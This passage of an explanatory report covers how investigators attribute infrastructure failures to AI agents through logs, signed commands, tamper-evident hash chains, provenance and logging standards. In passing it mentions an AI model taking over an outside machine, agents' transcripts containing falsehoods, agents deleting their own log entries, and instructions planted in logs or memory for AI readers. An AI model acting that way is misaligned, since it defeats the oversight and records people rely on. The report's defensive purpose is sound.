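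If part of a log is missing, the gap may itself be evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the log fails for ordinary reasons, which investigators can check in earlier months. If the utility's access log failed most evenings, the gap would be about equally probable under all four explanations, and the probability of agent error would be 95%. The blackout could not have started this gap, because the gap began 11 minutes before the commands.

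It can also be hard to tell whether a company lost a record or never kept one. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose that before deploying an AI system, companies publish a signed statement of what its logs will cover. An investigator could then tell which had happened.

American federal courts may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the case against that party, only if it intended to deprive its opponent of the records. EDRM's *Rule 37* contains the rule and its official commentary. The rule applies if a party should have kept the records for a current or foreseeable lawsuit but didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace them. Even without that intent, the judge may order measures to repair any harm to the other side, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. According to the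 commentary, intent is required because a carelessly lost record might have helped either side.

Lawsuits are easy to foresee after a regional blackout, so the duty to preserve records would probably begin almost at once. It would not cover logs the utility had routinely deleted the week before. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) covers lost electronic records but not physical objects. In *Silvestri v. General Motors*, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim because the plaintiff had destroyed the car, perhaps only negligently, before the company could examine it. A utility might therefore be penalized less for carelessly deleting an agent's transcript than for carelessly scrapping a relay.

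Missing records are sometimes recovered, as in a Florida lawsuit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered crucial data from a chip in the car. Tesla later said it had held the data on its own servers all along, according to The Spokesman-Review. The case ended in August 2025 with a $243 million verdict against the company. The two vehicle-data experts in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) concentrated on Tesla's failure to keep drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and on its weak monitoring of drivers. They did not credit the missing data for the size of the award.

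The EU's new product liability directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but they can ask the court for access to the manufacturer's evidence. If the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise (Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes this and two other presumptions). But presuming that a controller was defective would not by itself establish that the defect caused a blackout.

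### Graded wording

A finding should make clear which claims about an AI system the evidence supports. The following scale would work for most infrastructure failures.

| Wording | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of AI involvement in the records we examined." | A list of the records examined and of those missing |
| "No AI system was involved." | Complete records tracing every relevant action to people, equipment or fixed rules, without AI advice or AI-written code |
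| "We could not determine whether an AI system was involved." | Evidence that fits explanations with and without AI, and a note of what would settle the question |
| "An AI system probably sent the command." | A probability above 66% under reasonable starting assumptions, with the alternatives stated |
| "An AI system sent the command." | Matching records from at least two sources that no single party controls |
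| "The AI system's action contributed to the failure." | Proof of the action, and evidence that it made the failure likelier or worse |
| "The failure would not have occurred without the AI system's action." | Proof of the action, and a validated model or close comparison in which the failure disappears without it |

Investigators can add "probably" to either of the last two findings if the evidence is weaker. The ATSB also has a category, "other factor that increased risk", for dangerous conditions that may or may not have contributed. If an agent shared an account with people, that fact belongs in this category, whoever sent the commands.

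Sardianos and colleagues would set stricter limits. Under their scheme, investigators with only ordinary logs can suggest hypotheses but not draw conclusions. They can describe what happened if they have a sealed and complete record, claim causation if they have replays, and name the responsible party only if they have independent records under separate control. Requiring independent records is sensible before making an accusation, but a safety investigator who waited for them might leave a dangerous controller in service. Nobody has yet built and tested the scheme.

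Investigators who find that an agent acted should also state how far it acted on its own initiative. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes acts that a user directly instructed, acts that came from interpreting an ambiguous instruction, acts the agent initiated, and acts investigators cannot classify. It warns that even a complete record of an agent's inputs may not yield a single explanation.

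For the invented blackout, the investigators could write, "The AI agent probably sent the six commands, and the region would probably not have blacked out without them." They should add in a separate sentence, "We have low confidence in this finding, because the access log is incomplete and we cannot rule out an intruder." They should also date the finding and say what would change it, because explanations can change. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its models' behaviour within six weeks, and Sarao became a suspect in the flash crash only after five years.

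### Decisions that cannot wait

Governments and utilities often have to act before investigators finish. The research organisation RAND explored this in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which it ran four times from spring 2025 with about 50 participants in all. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Participants played senior American officials after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was responsible until a week later in the scenario, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

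The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it militarily, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They saw deterring China as incompatible with getting its help, so wrongly blaming China could have made an enemy of a partner they needed. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour more aggressive action.

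The participants therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The exercise shows what these participants would have recommended, but it didn't test whether those steps would have worked. The term "no-regret" is a little optimistic, because isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that depends on it.

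A utility can decide whether to suspend the agent by comparing costs. Suppose that suspending the agent in the worked example costs $50,000 a day in extra staff, another blackout would cost $200 million, and an agent that had caused the first would have a 1% chance each day of causing another. Leaving a faulty agent in charge would then cost an average of $2 million a day. Suspending the agent is therefore worthwhile if the probability of agent error is above 2.5%, and every estimate in the example is far higher.

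The utility can also change the shared password, give each operator a separate account and switch to a backup control computer. Together with suspending the agent, these steps guard against another failure, whichever of the four explanations is right. The utility should preserve the evidence first, as described earlier, unless commands are still going out.

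## The logs and provenance records that attribution needs

A utility can preserve only the records its systems were already making when the failure began. In the worked example, the investigators could not rule out an intruder because the agent shared an account with two operators and the access log had a 13-minute gap. The utility could have fixed both problems cheaply the year before. Investigators ask fairly predictable questions after a failure, so operators and developers can work out in advance which records to keep.

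### Six questions and their records

The table covers six of these questions. The time precision and retention periods are suggestions based on the cases described earlier, not legal requirements.

| Question | Record | Holder | Time precision | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system issued the command? | Numbered command, with the identity of the agent or person who sent it | Infrastructure operator | 1 millisecond (ms) | 5 years |
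| Which model version and settings was it running? | Hashes of the weights, instructions, surrounding code and settings; the files themselves | Operator for the hashes, developer for the files | 1 second | 5 years |
| What had it seen? | All inputs, tool replies and memory reads | Operator, or developer under contract | 1 ms | 1 year |
| What could it touch? | Permissions, and available tools with their versions | Operator | 1 second | 5 years |
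| Who approved the action? | The approval, what the approver saw, and any delegation | Operator | 1 second | 5 years |
| What did the infrastructure do next? | Breaker positions and voltages, or orders and trades, or network traffic | Grid operator, exchange or network owner | 1 ms for grids and networks, 0.1 ms for exchanges | 1 year |

Records need to be kept until somebody realises they matter, when a preservation order can protect them. After a blackout, people realise this within minutes. But Anthropic discovered only in August 2026 that one of its models had taken over an outside machine in January, by which time a log kept for six months would have been deleted. The trader Navinder Sarao became a suspect almost five years after the 2010 flash crash. Small records, such as commands and permissions, are therefore worth keeping for five years. Keeping bulky records that long is harder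 to justify, and a year seems a reasonable compromise.

An approval record should include what the approver saw. Suppose an operator approved a request to "adjust output at six stations" without opening the second page, the only place the amounts were shown. It would be misleading to report that a person had approved a cut of 1,500 MW.

Investigators may also have to explain why a controller did nothing. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated in May 2026, counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. If a controller logs "no action" every ten seconds, along with the readings it used, an investigator can tell whether it had crashed or was working but did not act.

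### What the published lists include

Ezell and colleagues divide the records that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Pustozerova and colleagues later produced a list for investigating attacks on agents, with input from 23 experts. It adds items relevant to such attacks.

Attribution also needs a record of everything an agent reads from its memory or writes to it. Suppose that on Monday an agent reads a forged notice that a power line is out of service, and saves the claim to memory as fact. On Friday it retrieves the claim and opens a breaker. Friday's transcript would show only that the false information came from the agent's own memory. Investigators would need the record of Monday's write to trace it to the notice.

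The later list also includes the chain of delegation, the messages between agents, and the identity under which each agent acted. An agent may work with a user's permissions or with its own. Unless investigators know which it used, they can't tell whether it bypassed the access controls or had too much access.

Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish what the design allowed from what happened. A utility's design may require a person to approve every breaker command, but an operator might turn on automatic approval for an hour during a storm. Investigators who relied on the design document would then wrongly conclude that a person had approved every command in that hour. Similarly, an agent may have access to forty tools and use three.

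However, the later list omits the model's version, random seed and temperature, all of which Ezell and colleagues include. Investigators might be unable to replay a task without these details, or to trace who delegated it without the later list, so an operator should combine the two lists.

Both lists include the version of each tool. Suppose an agent uses a program that calculates power flows, and one version reports figures in kilowatts that the agent reads as megawatts. If the supplier has since corrected this, investigators who rerun the agent with the current version won't reproduce the error. Ezell and colleagues also want the state of the tool before, during and after its use, because an agent's own log may not show a setting that somebody changed in an earlier session.

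A log can be complete and still be hard to interpret. An agent that works through a web browser may leave a record of clicks at screen positions, but an investigator can't tell what a click was meant to do unless the log also shows that the button there was labeled "Approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap and regard it as an open research problem.

Privacy is the most common objection to logs this detailed. They may contain customers' data or operators' conversations, and the EU's data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an organisation can keep much more evidence than it discloses. An operator could encrypt the full log, release it only to investigators, and publish a summary with coarse categories. Most inputs in a control room are measurements, so the conflict is also milder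 there than with a consumer chatbot. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where an agent's mistakes could be severe, even if nobody has reported an incident. Anthropic already extends its usual 30-day retention period to as much as two years when it detects a violation of its usage policies.

### Putting events in order

Suppose an AI controller's log shows that it ordered a solar farm to disconnect at 18:42:07.120. A recorder at a nearby substation shows the voltage jumping 30 ms earlier, at 18:42:07.090, so the controller appears to have reacted to the jump. But if the controller's clock was 50 ms fast, the order went out at 18:42:07.070, 20 ms before the jump, and may have caused it.

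If every clock is accurate to within some margin, investigators can be sure of the order of two events on different machines only if their timestamps differ by more than twice that margin. For example, the timestamps must be more than 100 ms apart if the margin is 50 ms, but only more than 2 ms apart if it is 1 ms.

Computers usually correct their clocks by exchanging messages with a time server. Suppose the controller sends a request when its own clock reads 200 ms past the second. The server receives the request at 160 ms and replies at 161 ms, and the reply arrives when the controller's clock reads 221 ms. By these clocks, the request arrived 40 ms before the controller sent it, and the reply took 60 ms. If both messages took the same time, each took 10 ms and the controller's clock is 50 ms fast. This estimate could be wrong by up to 10 ms, half the total travel time, if the messages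 took different times.

Operators who need more accuracy can get the time from satellites, as PMUs do, or use network equipment that measures its own delays. They should also log each clock error they measure, since investigators can correct for known errors.

Investigators can sometimes work out the order of events without accurate clocks. If a solar farm's log shows that it disconnected in response to command 8841, the controller must have sent that command before the disconnection. Every command should therefore carry a number that the receiving equipment copies into its own log.

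ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard on AI logging, asks for timestamps as accurate as is appropriate for the event and the system's purpose. The technical documentation must explain and justify the accuracy chosen. The draft sets no numerical tolerance, which makes sense for a standard that covers every kind of AI system, but grid regulators and exchanges will have to set tolerances themselves.

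### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder who gains access to a log can delete incriminating entries, and so can an AI agent with access to its own log. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. The usual method is a hash chain, which works because changing even one character of a text produces a completely different hash.

1. The logging program computes a hash of the first entry and stores it.
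2. It joins the second entry to the first entry's hash and computes a hash of the two together.
3. It continues in this way, so that each hash depends on every earlier entry.
4. Once a minute, it sends the latest hash to an organisation that the operator does not control, such as a regulator.
5. After an incident, investigators recompute the whole chain and compare it with the hashes held outside.

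If an intruder alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, the recomputed hashes of that entry and every later one will not match the stored hashes. An intruder who controls the logging machine could replace all 9,501 stored hashes, which would make the chain look intact. Investigators would still detect the change by comparing the chain with the outside copies, so step 4 is essential. Entries made since the last copy are unprotected, but if a copy is sent every minute, that is at most a minute of the log.

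A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that the log includes every event. It would have preserved the falsehoods that METR found in the OpenAI agents' transcripts. A separate program between the agent and its tools should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no access to it.

Deleting customer data stored directly in a hash chain would break the chain. An operator that may have to delete such data under privacy law can instead store the text elsewhere and put only a hash in the chain, computed from the text plus a secret random number. If the operator later deletes both the text and the number, the chain remains intact and nobody can use the hash to check a guess about what the text was.

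A related method, the Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. The operator can prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes, without revealing the other entries. This also helps protect trade secrets, because a developer can disclose only the disputed steps and prove that they are unaltered.

Detailed logs also attract attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues' list includes the tokens that an agent uses to log in to its tools, and anyone who stole the log could use any that were still valid. Logging a hash of each token instead is safer and still lets investigators match the token with other records. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows what an organisation reports may design an attack that won't show up in those reports, or may attack a competitor so that the mandatory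 report reveals the competitor's secrets. If investigators have AI agents read the logs, as Hugging Face did, an intruder can plant instructions in the logs for those agents to follow.

Operators also have to decide what happens if logging fails. The ISO/IEC draft requires the documentation to specify this and gives full log memory as an example of such a failure. A coding agent can stop until the log works again, but a controller that keeps a region's voltage stable probably should not stop. Handing control to a fixed-rule backup with its own log is safer in that case.

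### Signed commands and agent identifiers

The sender of a command can compute a digital signature from the command and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the command was signed with that secret key and has not been changed since. If the agent and the two operators in the worked example had each used a separate key, the investigators could have told which key was used to sign each of the six commands.

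A signed command should include the agent's identifier, the hash of its model and instructions, the task it was working on, and the command's number and time. The signing key should be held by the program that writes the log, not by the agent, because an agent that can read its key can be tricked into revealing it.

The signature on a command shows which key signed it, but not why the command was issued. If an agent obeys instructions hidden in a maintenance notice, its commands will still have valid signatures. An intruder who steals a key can also produce valid signatures, though special hardware can make keys very hard to copy.

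Any person or agent that delegates a task should also sign a statement of what the recipient may do and until when. Suppose a shift supervisor asks a planning agent to lower the voltage in one district, and the planning agent passes the work to a switching agent, which opens a breaker in the next district. If the planning agent's statement covered only the first district, the switching agent exceeded its permission and the controls failed to stop it. If the statement covered both districts, the planning agent passed on more authority than the supervisor gave it.

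Much of the equipment on today's grids is too old to check signatures. An operator can put a newer device in front of it to check each command and pass on only those with valid signatures. This works only if commands can't reach the equipment by another route.

An intruder who privately runs an open-weight model won't follow any logging rule. Signatures are still useful, because an unsigned command did not come through the operator's approved agents. Investigators can then concentrate on how somebody bypassed those agents, although they still won't know whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. A utility that runs an open-weight model itself is in a better position than one that rents a commercial model, because it has the weights and can replay an incident without asking anyone.

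### Code that an AI system wrote

A faulty program may run for years before it causes a failure, so investigators need to know where each part came from. Version-control systems such as Git record who submitted each change. But the author's name is ordinary text that anyone can type, and an engineer may submit code that a model wrote.

A coding tool can attach a provenance record to each change, giving the model version, the session in which the model wrote the code, and the person who reviewed it. The session is more informative than a label such as "AI-generated" because it shows what the engineer asked for and what the model had read. Investigators can also rerun the model many times from the same point in the session to find out whether it usually makes the same mistake.

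These records will have gaps. An engineer can copy code from a chatbot into a file by hand, and no tool will record where it came from. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the code, unless the company allows changes only through tools that apply the label.

The records should also connect the source code to the machines that run it. The build system should record which source files it used and compute a hash of the resulting program, and each server should log the hash of the program it is running. At Knight Capital, such a log would have shown that one of the eight servers was running different code, perhaps before the market opened. The failure also depended on a change made seven years earlier, when Knight moved the code that counted completed shares, so a company should keep these records for as long as the code is in use and for some years afterwards.

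### Saving enough for a replay

To replay a language model's decision, investigators need the model files and settings described earlier, along with:

- every input in its original order, including tool replies and any summaries that replaced older parts of the transcript
- the contents of the agent's memory, and any outside document that the agent or someone else could have changed
- the version and state of each tool

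Pustozerova and colleagues consider a version number sufficient for documents that don't change. The operator should save the whole text if there are no version numbers or if the agent can write to the source. A system that keeps learning in use also needs a saved copy of the weights after each update, or a record from which the developer can reproduce them.

Developers are unlikely to hand over their weights, which are among their most valuable trade secrets. They can instead agree in the contract to keep the weights, and give the utility the hash that investigators will need. But a developer might go out of business or delete an old model, so for critical infrastructure it would be sensible to leave an encrypted copy with a third party.

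Storing the weights is fairly cheap, because a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Keeping an old model working is harder, because it may need software and chips that the developer no longer uses. A developer could check once a year that the model still works by replaying a few logged decisions.

### What the storage would cost

Suppose an agent acts every five seconds, day and night. In six months (183 days), it takes about 3.16 million actions. Each action adds perhaps 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, commands and tool replies to the log, or about 10 kilobytes with time stamps and other details.

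| What the log saves at each action | Size per action | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| New text and details only | 10 kilobytes | 32 GB |
| Everything the model had in front of it, about 100,000 tokens | 400 kilobytes | 1,300 GB |
| A picture of the screen | 200 kilobytes | 630 GB |

Investigators can rebuild the second row from the first by joining the new pieces in order. Even if an operator saved the full text and the pictures, storing six months of records would cost about $38 a month at 2 cents per GB a month. Storing the records of 700 such agents, the number involved in the intrusion at Hugging Face, would cost about $27,000 a month. A conventional controller needs a similar amount of space. One that reads 500 four-byte measurements 50 times a second produces about 1,600 GB in six months.

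Saving the model's internal activations would cost much more. At 2 megabytes per token, which is plausible for a large model, the same agent would produce about 13 million GB. But the developer can recompute the activations from the weights and the text, apart from small rounding differences.

The price of storage is therefore a poor reason not to keep logs. The larger concerns are the cost of staff to secure and organise them and, according to the ISO/IEC draft, the effect on the AI system's performance. A delay of a few milliseconds could matter to a trading program, which may have to write its log after sending the order, but it would not matter to an agent that acts every five seconds.

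### Recording rules that already exist

Markets and power grids already have detailed recording rules, most of which regulators wrote with conventional software and equipment in mind.

| Rules | What they record | Clock tolerance | Retention | What an AI investigation would lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules | Orders, trades and the algorithm behind them | 0.1 ms for high-frequency trading, under the 2017 rule | 5 years | The algorithm's inputs; whether firms share a model |
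| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Orders in shares and options, by customer, from start to finish | 50 ms for brokers, 0.1 ms for exchanges | At least 5 years under the original rule | The model behind an order; all futures trading |
| North American grid standard PRC-002 | Breaker positions, faults and slower swings at selected sites | 2 ms | Retrievable for 10 days | Who or what sent the command |
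| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | None specified | At least 6 months | Set fields for tool calls, memory and delegation |

EU rules require an investment firm to report which person or algorithm decided on a trade and which one carried it out. Each algorithm must have a unique identifier that stays the same over time, so an investigator can find every trade that one firm's model made. But firms choose their own identifiers, so a model that six firms bought from one supplier would appear under six unrelated codes. In the earlier example, that shared model was the but-for cause of the crash.

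A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* explains that a 2025 regulation replaced the EU's 2017 clock rule from 2 March 2026. According to the European Commission, the new regulation covers trading venues, their members, and systematic internalisers, which are firms that regularly trade with clients outside an exchange.

The American audit trail is less precise about brokers, whose clocks may be off by up to 50 ms. Trading programs can react within a few milliseconds, so investigators often cannot tell which of two brokers acted first. Exchanges must keep much more accurate time, so investigators can order events there more reliably, but exchange timestamps do not show when a broker's model made its decision. The audit trail also excludes futures, so it would not have covered the E-Mini.

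The North American grid standard is the closest of the four to what a blackout investigation needs. The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended synchronised recorders after its investigators struggled to align the times of thousands of records. PRC-002 now requires recorders at selected points on the high-voltage grid, and a separate standard covers wind, solar and battery plants. With such a rule, investigators in Spain could have had many of the fault recordings they never received. But companies only have to keep the data retrievable for ten days, so investigators must request it quickly.

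The AI Act, by contrast, concentrates on the AI system. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists three purposes for these logs, none of which is to explain a particular failure: detecting risks and major changes, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and helping deployers oversee its operation.

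Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and that a gradually prepared attack may go unnoticed for more than six months. The logging duties have also been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

A power company that combined the clocks from the grid standard, the identifiers from the trading rules and the automatic logs from the AI Act would have most of what an investigator needs, but no regulator requires all three.

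### Two unfinished standards

The two new logging standards that companies may expect to fill in the details missing from the AI Act still appear to be unfinished. National standards bodies voted on the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that CEN's European standard had reached public comment. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed both as under development in July.

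Smith describes the international standard as the technical foundation and the European one as the link to the AI Act. Once the EU formally cites a European standard, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The EU announced the first such citation in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), but for a standard on quality management.

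CEN's draft has a better retention rule than the Act because it bases the retention period on what an investigator needs instead of a fixed length of time. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, though the provider will have to guess how long that will take. The draft counts the disruption of critical infrastructure as harm only when it could injure people or interfere with their fundamental rights. A long blackout would almost certainly qualify, but a market crash might not.

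The draft defines traceability too narrowly for attribution. Under Article 12, a system is traceable if an authority or provider can use its logs to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An AI controller could meet both conditions and still black out a region, since its approved version might contain the fault.

The ISO/IEC draft leaves more to providers' judgment, letting them choose which events to log according to risk. According to its introduction, nobody can fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. Providers should therefore revise their choice after near misses, when they learn which record was missing. According to VDE's summary, outsiders may see the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them once they are no longer needed. Investigators should agree in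 advance that "no longer needed" means after any appeal or lawsuit has ended.

### A minimum set and a fuller set

Any organisation that lets an AI system control infrastructure, or advise the people who do, should have at least the following:

- a separate account for every agent and every person
- a numbered record of each command and recommendation, which the equipment or person receiving it can refer to
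- hashes of the model, instructions, surrounding code and settings, updated with every change
- all inputs, tool replies, and memory reads and writes, for a year
- a history of permissions, tool versions and approvals
- clocks accurate to 1 ms wherever commands leave or arrive, with the measured errors in the log
- a hash chain, with the latest hash sent outside the organisation every minute

Most of this is ordinary software engineering, and a small utility could buy much of it from its suppliers. Separate accounts are the obvious place to start because they cost very little.

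For critical infrastructure, where a failure could cut off a region or stop a market, operators should add:

- a second copy of the logs, under another organisation's control and with its own power supply
- signed commands and signed delegations, with equipment that rejects anything unsigned
- the model's weights and a working copy of the software around them, held by a third party and tested every year
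- continuous recordings from the infrastructure, kept for a year instead of ten days
- provenance records for all code, from the coding session to the server that runs it
- a register, open to the regulator, of which companies use which supplier's model and version

The register would be the hardest to obtain, because suppliers may regard their customer lists as trade secrets. The regulator could keep it confidential and search it only after a failure.

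An operator can test its records before a failure happens. Once a year, it could pick a random command from several months earlier and ask someone outside the AI team to answer the six questions about it using only the records. If that person can't determine which system sent the command, investigators probably won't be able to either.
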